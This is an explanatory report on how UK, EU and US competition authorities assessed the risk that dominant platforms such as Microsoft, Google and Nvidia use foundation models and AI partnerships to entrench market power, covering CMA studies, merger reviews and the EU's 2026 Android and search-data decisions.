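# How dominant technology platforms could use foundation models to entrench their market power

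## How regulators stated the concern, 2023 to July 2024

A foundation model is a large machine-learning model that developers train on vast amounts of data and can adapt to many tasks. The best-known ones power ChatGPT, the chatbot OpenAI launched in November 2022. Building one takes scarce computer chips, large stores of data and specialist staff, and earning money from it requires a way to reach customers. A few technology companies already had most of these things when the models appeared. Google had its search engine and Android phones, Microsoft had Windows and Office, and both, like Amazon, rented out computing power through the cloud. Each is an incumbent platform, meaning a firm that already holds a strong position in a digital market.

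Since 2023, competition authorities in the UK, the European Union and the United States have worried that incumbent platforms will use foundation models to protect their market power or extend it into new markets. Foundation models could also weaken incumbents, since a good chatbot might draw people away from a search engine that has led its market for years. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the UK's competition and consumer protection regulator, described the concern in September 2023 and stated it more strongly in April 2024. In July 2024 it issued a joint statement with the EU and US authorities.

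### The competition terms

Market power is the ability to keep prices above, or quality below, the competitive level without losing most customers. The maker of an office suite has market power if it can raise the subscription price and most offices keep paying because their files are in the suite and their staff are used to it. Search is free to its users, so a search engine's market power is more likely to show in lower quality, such as a page crowded with advertisements, or in higher prices for advertisers. Competition law generally allows a firm to have market power but limits how the firm may use it.

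Foreclosure means denying rivals an input or a route to customers, so that they compete less effectively or leave the market. For example, the owner of a search engine could stop selling search results to a chatbot company that needs them as an input. The maker of an office suite could cut off rival assistants' route to customers by preventing them from opening its documents.

Tying means selling one product only to customers who also take another, as when a customer can get an office suite only by also taking its maker's AI assistant. Bundling means selling several products together, such as the suite and the assistant at a single price. Self-preferencing means that a platform favours its own service over rival services that depend on the platform, as when a search engine puts its own AI-written answer above competing answer services regardless of which is better. Customers may well like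 having these products integrated, because an assistant that can read the document on the screen is handier than one in another window. Regulators therefore could not simply object to integration itself.

### The September 2023 report

The CMA opened its review in May 2023 and published its findings that September. It consulted more than 70 developers, business users, consumer groups, academics and others, and estimated that about 160 foundation models had been developed since 2018. *AI Foundation Models* (2023) examined model development separately from the products that companies build with the models. It did not define markets formally, as a competition case would require, and it left most of the large questions open.

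The evidence on whether newcomers could develop models was mixed. Meta trained its LLaMA model on 2,048 specialised chips for 21 days, at an estimated computing cost of about $4 million, and OpenAI reportedly spent over $100 million to develop GPT-4. Adapting an existing model was far cheaper. Researchers turned LLaMA into a capable chatbot, Vicuna, for about $300. A newcomer could therefore enter cheaply below the frontier, as long as someone kept releasing strong models to adapt. At the frontier, most developers had to rent computing power, and the three main suppliers (Amazon, Microsoft and Google) also sold AI services. Some people told the CMA that a partnership with a cloud company was "critically important".

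Data was less clearly a barrier. Meta, OpenAI and Stability AI had each trained a prominent model entirely on freely available material. But researchers had estimated that developers could exhaust the stock of high-quality public text within three years, which would make private data more important. Some people the CMA consulted also thought that search companies had an advantage in gathering public data. Website owners often block or slow down the automated programs that copy their pages, but they let search engines' programs through because they want to appear in search results. The press also reported that Microsoft was raising the price of access to its Bing search index and restricting its use. The CMA did not decide whether private data would become necessary to compete.

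It described good and bad outcomes based on these uncertainties. In the good case, several independent firms compete to produce leading models, newcomers can get the inputs they need, and developers offer both open and closed models. Businesses can choose among models and switch suppliers, and consumers can take their data with them when they leave a service. In the bad case, a handful of firms control the inputs, offer only closed models and set unfair terms, and people are locked into one company's range of products.

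The CMA used office software and search as test cases. Google, Microsoft, Adobe and Slack were all adding AI features to their office products. They could steer existing customers to the new features and use data from existing services to improve them, which start-ups such as Notion and Jasper could not do on the same scale. In search, ChatGPT looked like a possible threat to Google. One person the CMA consulted thought any displacement could take a long time because of the chatbot's error rate. Another said rivals would still be unable to match Google's control over default settings and its store of data. The CMA declined to predict the result in either market.

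Under the CMA's test for foreclosure, a firm that both licenses a model and sells finished products has an incentive to shut out its rivals if it expects more profit from trying to monopolise the market for those products than from licensing. In a hypothetical case, a developer earns £10 million a year by licensing its model to rival makers of office software, and also sells its own suite. Cutting off the rivals costs it that £10 million, so it gains only if the customers who then switch to its suite bring in more profit than that. In 2023 firms were still working out how to make money from the technology, and the CMA could not say whether foreclosure would be more profitable than licensing.

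On the same day it proposed seven principles to guide the market. The CMA's *Proposed principles to guide competitive AI markets and protect consumers* gives them in the following terms:

- **Accountability:** developers and deployers answer for what their models tell consumers.
- **Access:** key inputs stay available without unnecessary restrictions.
- **Diversity:** the market sustains a range of business models, both open and closed.
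- **Choice:** businesses have enough options to decide how they use the models.
- **Flexibility:** customers can switch between models or use several at once.
- **Fair dealing:** firms avoid anti-competitive self-preferencing, tying and bundling.
- **Transparency:** consumers and businesses learn about the risks and limits of what a model produces.

The principles were not binding. The CMA asked companies to follow them, and could still use its ordinary powers under competition and consumer law against companies that broke the law.

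### What changed by April 2024

In September 2023 the CMA had not reached a view on how likely features that weaken competition were to emerge in markets for AI products. Seven months later it was much more worried, and its *AI Foundation Models Technical update report* (2024) described the sector as "developing in ways that risk negative market outcomes".

Regulators were concerned because the position of the largest firms had changed, even though there was no shortage of models. Developers had released more than 120 between September 2023 and March 2024, bringing the known total to over 330. But Microsoft had put its Copilot assistant into Windows, Office and Bing, Google had added its Gemini model to its office software, and Meta had built chatbots into its messaging apps. The same firms were also signing agreements with many of the independent developers who might have challenged them.

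The CMA now named three linked risks:

- Firms that control critical inputs, such as computing power, data and expertise, may restrict access to them to shield themselves from competition.
- Incumbents may use their strength in consumer or business markets to distort people's choice of AI services and to hold back rival products.
- Partnerships between major players may reinforce or extend the market power that those players already have.

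Microsoft's relationship with OpenAI shows why the CMA treated its concerns about inputs, partnerships and routes to customers as linked. Microsoft supplied OpenAI's computing power, invested billions of dollars in the company, and put OpenAI's models into Office and Windows.

CMA staff found more than 90 relationships that Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Apple and the chip designer Nvidia had formed since 2019 with developers of models and with companies that deploy them or supply data and tools. In most of these, the large firm did not appear to have bought a stake of half or more, and often several of the large firms had backed the same company. The CMA worked from public sources and counted any relationship that one of the firms publicly described as a partnership or collaboration, so a deal to list a start-up's model in a cloud catalogue counts alongside a multibillion-dollar investment.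 The findings are good evidence that the large firms had connections throughout the industry, but they are little help in judging how many of those connections gave them control.

The CMA listed the features that would make it worry about a deal: existing power over a critical input, a highly capable model, existing power in the markets where firms would use that model, and one partner's influence over what the other develops or sells. It also suspected that companies had structured some deals to stay outside the merger rules.

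The final list had six principles: access, diversity, choice, fair dealing, transparency and accountability. Flexibility was no longer a separate principle, and choice now covered the freedom to switch.

### Ability and incentive

The CMA's main argument in its April update was that some incumbents could have an incentive to shape the market for foundation models, because the models threaten the businesses that give these firms their existing power. The firms also have the ability to do so, because they hold strong positions in the inputs to the models and control the points where people access the finished services.

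The concern depends on a company having both products to protect and control over something its rivals need. A cloud company with no consumer products to protect would normally want to sell computing power to everyone, and a search company that feared chatbots but controlled nothing that chatbot makers needed could only try to build a better product.

The threat to existing business also changes the foreclosure calculation from 2023. Suppose the imaginary developer with £10 million of licence income fears that a rival using its model will take £50 million a year from its established office suite. Cutting off the rival would then be profitable even if the developer gained no new customers. The 2024 argument is stronger than the earlier one because it no longer depends on how firms will eventually earn money from AI. It does depend on the threat being real and on the incumbent's managers believing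 in it. In April 2024 the CMA wrote only that AI "may" threaten incumbents' positions.

### From integration to a data loop

The route from a convenient product to a closed market has several steps, and a regulator would need evidence for each.

A firm that controls a phone, browser or office suite can preinstall its own assistant, integrate it into the software, or give it technical compatibility that outside assistants lack. The CMA pointed to particularly strong evidence that default settings influence what people do in digital markets. A rival with a better assistant may still lose customers if they have to find it, install it and then do without some functions.

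A platform can add to that advantage if it is the only one in its market with access to the best model, or if it gets access on better terms. Competing products then have to use a weaker model or accept worse terms. A platform can get this access by building the model itself or by partnering with the developer.

Competition authorities use the term "data feedback loop" for an effect that could make a temporary lead last. For example, a search engine that handles most of a country's queries might add answers from a leading model to the top of its results page. People read the answers, click on links, rephrase their questions and rate the answers. The company's engineers use some of this data to fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller and more carefully chosen set of examples. The answers improve, more people stay, and the company collects more data. A newcomer with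 a hundredth of the traffic might see an unusual question once for every hundred times the larger company sees it, so it has less to learn from.

The feedback loop works well in search because an answer that helps one person will often help the next person who asks a similar question. The CMA noted that this is less true where each user's needs are very specific. One accountant's questions about a spreadsheet may do little to improve the answers another accountant gets. An AI office assistant could instead keep users by learning how each of them writes and works, because anyone who switched would have to start again with an assistant that hadn't learned their habits.

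In 2023, the weakest step in the feedback argument was the one from user data to a better model. Developers did not feed this data straight back into their models. People had to review it first for quality and safety, and updates came at irregular intervals. Two of those the CMA consulted considered the feedback effect immaterial for this reason, and a third thought it was too early to tell. But a company with a large user base reported that it had not yet seen diminishing returns from user feedback. The CMA drew no conclusion, though it expected the effect to grow considerably if developers could feed the data back automatically and in real time. In April 2024, it still described the loop as a possibility. The case for self-reinforcing dominance was therefore much less settled than the case about placement, which rests on well-documented behaviour.

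### The joint statement of July 2024

On 23 July 2024, four competition officials issued the *Joint statement on competition in generative AI foundation models and AI products*: Margrethe Vestager, the European Commission's competition chief; Sarah Cardell, chief executive of the CMA; Jonathan Kanter, who headed competition enforcement at the US Department of Justice; and Lina Khan, chair of the US Federal Trade Commission. The statement named three risks that closely match the CMA's: concentrated control of key inputs, the entrenchment or extension of market power in AI-related markets, and arrangements between key players that could amplify both.

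Vestager and colleagues listed fewer principles than the CMA had: fair dealing, interoperability and choice. Interoperability is the ability of one firm's product to work with another's, for example a rival assistant's ability to use a phone's system functions. The CMA had treated it as a condition for a good outcome, but not as a separate principle. Vestager and colleagues also said they would closely scrutinise any claim that interoperability requires sacrifices of privacy or security, a defence that platform owners could be expected to use. Their list omits the CMA's principles of access and diversity, although they addressed inputs and the variety of products elsewhere in the text.

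Regulators also worried that if only a few AI companies buy articles, pictures and other material, those companies might be able to dictate terms to the people who create it. Economists call this monopsony power.

The statement had no legal force of its own. Its signatories wrote that their decisions would remain "sovereign and independent", and they committed to using their existing powers where appropriate. It imposed no new duties on companies or on the signatories' successors, so the commitment would last only as long as each agency's leaders chose to keep it.

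### The argument over acting early

The CMA's own work contains much of the case against intervention. In April 2024 it accepted that integration can bring innovation and efficiency, that partnerships may be essential to the success of independent developers, and that several firms were competing intensely for investment and talent. ChatGPT had become the fastest-growing app in history, although OpenAI had little market presence before its release. Mistral AI, a French start-up, raised $113 million when it was four weeks old. This evidence suggests that incumbents had not yet closed the market.

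Doubts also came from inside Google, where an engineer argued in a memo leaked in 2023 that open-source models were cheaper, easier to customise and less restricted than closed ones, and that neither Google nor OpenAI had a lasting advantage over them. The engineer was writing about business strategy, not regulation, but if the memo was right, competition from open-source models would, without intervention, remove much of the danger that the authorities described.

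Regulation can also end up protecting the large companies it is meant to restrain, because they can afford lawyers and compliance staff more easily than small ones. The CMA acknowledged this in 2023, when it warned that overly burdensome regulation could itself lead to concentration and become a significant barrier to entry. An authority that acts on a forecast also risks being wrong, and the CMA admitted that it could not make confident forecasts about such a young technology.

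The regulators replied by pointing to earlier digital markets. The CMA's reports on online advertising in 2020 and mobile phones in 2022 both covered markets that a few firms had long dominated. Some markets where companies were now introducing foundation models already had features, such as network effects and high returns to data, that can tip a market towards one or a few suppliers. Once that has happened, a better product may not be enough to reverse it. Cardell therefore argued in the CMA's September 2023 announcement for thinking ahead "rather than waiting for problems to emerge". In their joint statement, the regulators likewise promised to address risks "before they become entrenched or irreversible harms".

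The comparison with earlier markets is reasonable but imperfect. An extra search or social media post costs the platform almost nothing, which helped the leaders grow very large. Every answer from a foundation model uses computing power, and the CMA recognised that this cost becomes substantial at scale. That expense makes rapid expansion harder, even for incumbents, but it probably favours firms that own their data centres and can run models more cheaply than those that rent.

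The strength of the objection also depends on what "acting early" means. By July 2024 the authorities' common programme consisted of principles, monitoring and a readiness to use existing law, and a mistaken forecast would do little harm under such a programme. A binding order to redesign a product would need much better evidence than these documents contain, since the CMA labelled its 2023 examples of exclusionary conduct hypothetical. In May 2024 Parliament passed an act that lets the CMA give a firm strategic market status and impose tailored conduct rules on it, but those powers did not start until January 2025. In the meantime, merger control was the most direct way to test the concern about partnerships, and the CMA had been examining Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI since before the April update.

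## Merger reviews of Microsoft–OpenAI and other AI partnerships, 2023 to 2026

The CMA had already spent seven months asking whether Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI amounted to a merger when the UK, EU and US authorities issued their joint statement in July 2024. Because Microsoft had not bought OpenAI, merger law would cover the partnership only if it gave Microsoft enough control over OpenAI.

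### When a partnership counts as a merger

UK law recognises three levels of control. Material influence, the lowest, is the ability to influence a company's policy, meaning its strategy and its behaviour in the market. De facto control is the ability to determine that policy in practice. The highest level is a controlling interest, or full legal control. An investor that can veto some of a company's plans may therefore have material influence without having de facto control.

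The CMA can review a deal in which a company acquires any of these levels or moves from a lower one to a higher one. The deal must also pass a size test. In 2024, according to the CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with Mistral AI* (2024), either the target needed UK turnover above £70 million, or the two companies together had to supply at least 25% of some product or service in the UK and the deal had to add to their share. The CMA has four months to refer a completed deal for an in-depth investigation, counted from the deal itself or from when its main facts became known, whichever is later.

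Microsoft accepted that it had been able to materially influence OpenAI's policy since it first invested in 2019. According to the CMA's *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), officials had seen no reason to investigate that investment, because the AI industry was at a much earlier stage and OpenAI was not selling anything in the UK. Microsoft sent the CMA a briefing note in February 2023, after investing again, and officials decided that its level of control had probably not changed. By the end of that year, the time limit for reviewing the influence acquired in 2019 had long passed, so the CMA could act only if Microsoft had since moved from material influence to de facto control.

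The 2019 decision was reasonable given what officials knew, but it left the CMA without the power to review Microsoft's influence over OpenAI by the time ChatGPT made the company important. Microsoft had gained that influence when OpenAI had no UK business for a merger review to protect.

### Why the CMA opened the case

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019, an undisclosed sum in March 2021 and $10 billion in January 2023. A further investment in October 2024 brought the total to over $13 billion. Throughout this period, a non-profit controlled OpenAI's commercial business, and the non-profit's board could dismiss the chief executive.

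On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman as chief executive without consulting Microsoft. Two days later, Microsoft announced that it had hired Altman to run a new research laboratory. A large majority of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned, and Microsoft publicly offered to hire any of them. On 21 November, OpenAI announced that Altman would return and that new directors would replace most of the board.

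To an outsider, it looked as though Microsoft might have reversed a decision by the board that was supposed to control OpenAI. The CMA invited comments on 8 December and said it would examine whether Microsoft's control had increased.

The CMA's main worry was foreclosure, meaning that if Microsoft controlled OpenAI, it could refuse OpenAI's models to rival cloud companies and software makers, or offer them on worse terms. Customers in the CMA's separate study of cloud computing considered these models the best available. Microsoft was also one of the two largest cloud suppliers in the UK and had a strong position in office software. The concern about cloud computing was partly a forecast, since the same study found that access to models had not yet become a strong reason for customers to choose one cloud over another.

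The CMA had two other concerns. OpenAI buys so much specialised computing power that its choice of supplier could affect competition among the cloud companies that sell it. Microsoft and OpenAI also competed in developing models and in chatbots, and greater control of OpenAI by Microsoft could weaken that rivalry.

### The evidence on control

Microsoft had little formal say in how OpenAI was run. It could not appoint a director, and its voting rights mostly covered the protections that financial investors normally receive. Earlier agreements had allowed it to appoint a director to the non-profit's board, but it never did. It gained a non-voting observer's seat in December 2023 and gave it up in July 2024.

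The companies' internal documents showed a closer relationship. Senior people at the two firms were in regular contact, and the CMA found instances in which Microsoft had used its position as largest funder to exert "considerable influence" over OpenAI's commercial policy. The published decision omits most of the details because they are commercially confidential.

The documents showed that Microsoft had played a smaller part in the events of November 2023 than it had publicly appeared to. Microsoft had less than an hour's notice of Altman's dismissal and very little direct contact with the board afterwards. The CMA thought Altman might not have returned without Microsoft's support, but OpenAI's own staff and executives had organised the petition and applied much of the pressure. Altman consulted Microsoft about the new board, but its views were not decisive. The CMA concluded that Microsoft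 had been "an influential actor, rather than a driver of these events".

Microsoft had a stronger hold over OpenAI through computing power. For several years Microsoft was OpenAI's only supplier, and the contract required OpenAI to host all its models and services on Azure, Microsoft's cloud. As OpenAI's computing needs grew, this dependence limited what OpenAI could sell and made it harder to work with companies that used other clouds.

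Microsoft and OpenAI loosened the arrangement on 21 January 2025, while the inquiry was still running. Microsoft now had a right of first refusal on new capacity, so OpenAI could go elsewhere for whatever Microsoft did not supply. Microsoft also agreed that OpenAI could build extra capacity with others, mainly for research and training. This allowed for Stargate, a venture with SoftBank, Oracle and the investment firm MGX that planned to spend an initial $100 billion on data centres and other infrastructure for OpenAI. The terms for OpenAI's application programming interface (API), the service through which other companies build the models into their own software, did not change, and Microsoft remained its sole host. The API mattered more to Microsoft's rivals than any other part of the arrangement.

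Microsoft also had an exclusive licence to OpenAI's intellectual property, except for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most work at least as well as people. In early 2023 OpenAI asked Microsoft about collaborating with a company whose software competed with a Microsoft product. The collaboration did not go ahead, and the other company apparently built its own product through the API. When Apple proposed putting ChatGPT features into its devices, OpenAI also discussed this with Microsoft, which seems to have been content with the deal in the end.

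OpenAI sometimes acted against Microsoft's interests. It launched a version of ChatGPT aimed at Microsoft's business customers and connected ChatGPT to Google's file storage as well as Microsoft's. In October 2024 it raised $6.6 billion from investors including Thrive Capital, SoftBank and Nvidia, which made it less dependent on Microsoft's money.

The two companies' own accounts should be read with some care. OpenAI at first told the CMA that Microsoft had neither material influence nor de facto control over it. It later gave examples of how Microsoft could use its hold over critical inputs. By then OpenAI was planning a restructuring that would affect Microsoft's stake, so it had an interest in stressing the pressure it was under. But the CMA also had internal Microsoft documents that supported its finding that Microsoft's influence was considerable.

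### The decision and its critics

On 5 March 2025 the CMA decided that Microsoft had "a high degree of material influence" over OpenAI but could not control its policy. The level of control had not changed, so there was no merger to review. The CMA gave particular weight to the recent changes in computing supply, so the inquiry might have ended differently a few months earlier.

It therefore did not assess harm to competition. It did not decide whether the partnership met the size tests or whether Microsoft had restricted rivals' access to OpenAI's models. It wrote that its lack of jurisdiction was not "a finding that no competition concerns arise".

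The merger test can therefore miss an exclusive contract that forecloses rivals even though neither party controls the other. Microsoft could keep OpenAI's models off rival clouds without determining OpenAI's general policy, because their contract required OpenAI to use Azure. The CMA can examine such a contract under the rules against anti-competitive agreements and abuse of a dominant position, but those cases take longer and require the authority to prove an infringement.

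Critics saw the outcome as political. The government had been pressing regulators to do more for economic growth, and in January 2025 it replaced the CMA's chair with Doug Gurr, a former head of Amazon's UK business. Foxglove, a campaign group, complained that the CMA had held the case for more than a year and then dropped it within weeks of Gurr's arrival. The formal inquiry also looked oddly short. According to the CMA's *Microsoft / OpenAI partnership merger inquiry* (2023), it began on 4 March 2025 and ended the next day, but the CMA's full decision cites evidence the two companies had submitted from December 2023 onward.

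The CMA answered that Parliament had limited its powers and that the facts did not meet the test. The published reasoning partly supports this. The change in the computing contract could explain the timing without any government involvement, and Joel Bamford, the CMA's executive director for mergers, signed the decision instead of the chair. But the CMA also admitted that no "bright line" separates material influence from de facto control, so officials had to use their judgement. Outsiders cannot check how close the evidence came to meeting the test because of the deletions, so political pressure remains possible, though unproven.

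### Mistral, Inflection and Anthropic

The CMA decided four other cases in 2024, and reached the question of competition in only one of them.

Microsoft's partnership with Mistral AI was the easiest case for the CMA. Microsoft had invested €15 million in bonds convertible into less than 1% of the French developer's shares. Mistral had agreed to use Azure and to offer its models there, but it got most of its computing power elsewhere and sold its models through Amazon and others. The CMA found no material influence. It said a supply contract could create such influence only if the developer depended on the supplier, for example because the contract was exclusive or required the supplier's consent to commercial decisions. Weil, a law firm, noted that earlier tests of material influence had mostly concerned minority shareholdings, and that the AI cases let the CMA consider the role of contracts.

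In March 2024 Microsoft hired almost the whole team of Inflection AI, including two co-founders, Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan, and took a non-exclusive licence to its technology, without buying the company. In *Microsoft Corporation’s hiring of certain former employees of Inflection*, the CMA decided that a group of employees could count as a business, since the team's know-how let Microsoft continue Inflection's work. The deal also met the 25% test, partly because the CMA counted ChatGPT as a Microsoft product, given Microsoft's influence over OpenAI. The CMA cleared the deal because Inflection's chatbot, Pi, had a very small share of UK visits and had struggled to keep users, and competitors could easily have copied its features.

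Amazon invested $4 billion in Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, and became its main cloud supplier. In *Amazon.com Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC*, the CMA based its decision entirely on size. Anthropic's UK turnover was below £70 million and the two companies did not reach a 25% share of any product or service, so the CMA left the question of material influence open. A developer that is important worldwide can therefore be too small in the UK for a review.

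Google had also invested in Anthropic, and in this case the CMA did examine the investor's influence. *Alphabet Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) found that Google held only non-voting shares, had no seat on the board and was one of several suppliers. Google could consult Anthropic's management about major business decisions, but other investors had the same or similar rights, and the contact recorded in internal documents was mostly technical. The CMA learned of these consultation rights only in April 2024, while investigating Amazon's deal, although the first version of the letter granting them dated from October 2022.

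Amazon's investment in Anthropic counted in Google's favour, because a second powerful investor made Anthropic less likely to defer to Google. That reasoning makes sense for deciding who controls Anthropic, but it fits less well with the CMA's wider concern, raised in April 2024, that a handful of large firms had links to developers throughout the industry. Under merger law, authorities assess one buyer and one target at a time, so several partnerships can each fall below the threshold while together leaving few developers independent of the large firms.

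### The American and European positions

In January 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to provide information about their partnerships. A year later its staff published *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025). Because this was a study and not a merger case, staff could describe the deals without first proving control.

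Staff at the US Federal Trade Commission found that cloud companies investing in AI developers had obtained large equity stakes or rights to future equity, shares of revenue, and rights to consultation, control or exclusivity. The contracts also required developers to spend much of the investment on the investor's own cloud services. A large part of the money therefore returns to the investor as sales, and the developer builds its systems around the investor's chips and software. Staff warned that the deals could make switching harder, limit other firms' access to computing power and engineers, and give cloud companies sensitive information about the developers' technology and business. They did not find that any company had broken the law. Two of the five commissioners, Melissa Holyoak and Andrew Ferguson, who became chair days later, dissented in part from the staff report.

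Fortune (2024) reported in May that EU regulators saw no need to formally investigate Microsoft and OpenAI, because the partnership fell short of a takeover. EU merger law requires control, meaning decisive influence, which is a higher bar than the UK's material influence. Vestager confirmed in June 2024 that the Commission had not found lasting control, but said it would ask for more information about whether the exclusivity clauses harmed competitors. That question was closer to the CMA's concern about foreclosure than to either merger test.

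### How the partnership changed after the decision

Microsoft and OpenAI have since removed most of the exclusivity themselves. Microsoft announced new terms in October 2025, when OpenAI reorganised its commercial business as a public benefit corporation (Microsoft, 2025), and further changes on 27 April 2026 (Microsoft, 2026).

| Term | At the CMA's decision, March 2025 | October 2025 | April 2026 |
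|---|---|---|---|
| New computing capacity | Microsoft has a right of first refusal | Right of first refusal ends; OpenAI commits to a further $250 billion of Azure services | Microsoft remains the primary cloud partner |
| OpenAI's API | On Azure only | On Azure only until AGI, except for US national security customers | On any cloud |
| Microsoft's licence | Exclusive, except for AGI and some other technology | Exclusive until AGI; rights to models and products run to 2032 | Non-exclusive, to 2032 |

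The October agreement left Microsoft with about 27% of OpenAI, worth roughly $135 billion, and let OpenAI develop some products jointly with other companies. OpenAI was already turning to Microsoft's competitors before the last restrictions ended. Windows Central reported that OpenAI had reached a $50 billion agreement with Amazon in February 2026. Foley (2026) noted in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* that OpenAI had cloud deals with both Amazon and Google by the time of the April amendment.

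These changes remove much of the basis for the CMA's fear about cloud computing, since Microsoft can no longer use the contract to keep OpenAI's models off rival clouds. But OpenAI's products still normally reach Azure first, OpenAI pays Microsoft a share of its revenue, up to a cap, until 2030, and Microsoft remains a major shareholder. Microsoft can also keep using OpenAI's models in its own software until 2032, although rival software makers can now get them through other clouds.

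Commercial pressure ended Microsoft's exclusivity with OpenAI without an order from any regulator, which supporters of the CMA's restraint can cite in its favour. OpenAI needed more computing power than Microsoft would supply, and it had become valuable enough to bargain. A smaller developer would have had less power to renegotiate. The API also stayed exclusive to Azure until more than three years after ChatGPT's launch, while businesses were choosing their first AI suppliers. No authority has established how many customers Microsoft gained in that time.

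### Nvidia and Hugging Face

In September 2026 Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips, agreed to pay $12.9 billion for Hugging Face, which runs the website where developers share and download open models and data. According to Stan's *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (2026), the US Justice Department is asking whether the purchase would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI" and use it to hurt rivals. Reuters attributed this account to two unnamed people. EconoTimes' *Reuters Says DOJ Asks How Nvidia-Hugging Face Deal Could Affect AI Rivals* (2026) reported that CNBC had separately confirmed that there was an inquiry.

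Nvidia is proposing to buy the whole company, so officials can assess the effect on competition without first arguing about how much influence Nvidia would have. As a chip seller, Nvidia could, for instance, give prominence to models that run best on its own hardware, or be slow to support competitors' hardware. The harm would depend on how easily developers could move to another site. They can publish an open model on more than one site, which limits the owner's power, but a site where most people already look for models is hard to replace.

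The Justice Department is also reportedly examining whether Nvidia designed its $20 billion deal with Groq, a rival chip company, to avoid a merger review. Nvidia licensed Groq's technology and hired its top executives, much as Microsoft had done with Inflection.

Nvidia has promised that Hugging Face will stay independent and will not favour Nvidia's hardware over competing chips. As of 4 December 2026, Nvidia still expected to complete its purchase of the company in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026). If the Justice Department decides that the promise matters to competition, it could seek a court-approved settlement that makes the promise binding.

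## AI assistants on phones, in search and in messaging, 2025 and 2026

Google added its Gemini assistant to Android phones without buying another company, so regulators could not review the move under merger law. The law against abuse of a dominant position did apply, but such cases take years. The European Commission fined Google in 2018 over its licensing terms for Android, and the EU's highest court rejected Google's appeal only in July 2026, according to Law360's *EU Top Court Upholds €4.1B Google Android Fine*. In the meantime, ChatGPT launched and gained hundreds of millions of users. The EU and the UK now also have laws that let them set duties for large platforms without first proving an abuse.

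### How the two regimes work

Under the EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA), large platforms that the European Commission designates as "gatekeepers" for particular services must meet a fixed list of duties for those services. According to the Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026), Google has had to comply since 7 March 2024 for its search engine, Android and several other services. Among other duties, Google must let outside developers use the Android features that its own products use, and share anonymised search data with rival search engines on fair terms.

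If a duty is too general to have much effect, the Commission can open specification proceedings and specify what the company must do. The decision is binding, but it is not a finding that the company broke the law, and it carries no fine.

Under the UK regime, in force since January 2025, the CMA can give a firm strategic market status (SMS) in a digital activity only if it finds that the firm has substantial and entrenched market power and a strategically significant position in that activity. Designation imposes no immediate duties, but it lets the CMA write conduct requirements for that firm and consult on them. By September 2026 the CMA had made three designations, in search and mobile platforms. It has also proposed one for Microsoft.

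The EU duties applied sooner, but Google's first offer of search data had little effect, and PPC Land described uptake as negligible. The Commission found that Google had removed between 90% and 100% of unique queries from the data and had excluded AI chatbots that provide search. In January 2026 the Commission opened specification proceedings on both search data and Android, and it adopted its two decisions on 16 July.

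### What rival assistants gain on Android

About 60% of mobile users in Europe have an Android phone. According to the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*, Gemini had almost exclusive use of many of the functions that make a phone assistant useful. Google must now open 11 features:

| Purpose | Features |
|---|---|
| Starting the assistant | A long press on the home button or navigation handle; a wake word that works even when the screen is off |
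| Understanding the user's situation | App data stored on the phone; suggestions based on what the user is doing; live input from sensors such as the microphone, camera and screen |
| Acting for the user | Tasks that other apps make available to assistants; operating apps through their screens; changing phone settings |
| Running AI on the phone | Google's on-device models that outsiders can already use; the rival's own on-device models; working in the background |

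Access must be free, as effective as Gemini's and available on other manufacturers' Android phones. A rival must get access even if the user has not made it the default assistant. When Google adds a function to one of these features for its own services, it must offer that function to rivals at the same time.

Suppose someone with ChatGPT on an Android phone wants to order their usual meal from a restaurant. Before the changes, they have to open the ChatGPT app by hand. ChatGPT can suggest a dish, but it can't operate the delivery app in the background, because Google reserves that function for its own services. After the changes, they can start ChatGPT by saying its wake word, even when the phone's screen is off. ChatGPT can look up their last order, if the delivery app shares that data. It can then open the app in a separate virtual window, choose the dish and add the address. The user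 must consent to this access, and OpenAI may first need to have ChatGPT certified as safe enough.

Phone manufacturers can still preinstall one assistant, make it the default and charge for the position. The decision will therefore let rival assistants do what Gemini does, but it leaves Google's advantage in placement largely intact, because many users will still have to find and install a rival first.

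### Which search data Google must share

The decision on search data addresses the data feedback loop, in which a search engine with more users learns more from them. Under the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*, Google must share the queries people enter, the results they see, the position of each result and what people do with the results. It does not have to share its algorithms.

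AI chatbots with search functions can apply. The provider must have offered search in the EU for at least two years, or be less than two years old and have raised more than €50 million. Its search service must also have averaged at least 50,000 monthly users in the EU over the past year. ChatGPT has offered web search since 2024, so OpenAI should be able to meet the two-year requirement. An older AI company that added search only last year would seem not to qualify.

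Recipients may use the data to interpret queries, rank pages and decide which pages to index. They may not use it to train general-purpose AI models, profile consumers or systematically copy Google's results. Recipients can therefore use it to help a chatbot find better pages, but not to improve the general model that writes the answer. Each recipient can have the data for up to five years, and Google can delay sharing each query by at least seven days. The price normally covers the extra cost of sharing plus a reasonable return.

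### Google's objections and the safeguards

Google has challenged both decisions at the EU's General Court. According to Telecompaper's *Google appeals EU orders on AI access and search data*, Google argues that they would weaken privacy safeguards and create security risks for Europeans. Sood (2026), in *Google is pushing back against opening up Android AI and Search*, reported Google's more specific claim that rivals could see people's personal searches without sufficient anonymisation. The challenge does not automatically suspend the decisions.

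The security concern is serious, because an assistant that can read the screen and operate other apps could do a lot of damage if it were malicious or an attacker took control of it. For five of the most sensitive features, including screen automation and access to stored app data, the Commission lets Google require assistants to meet objective privacy and security standards before they get access. Google and independent third parties will certify the assistants, and Google cannot add commercial conditions.

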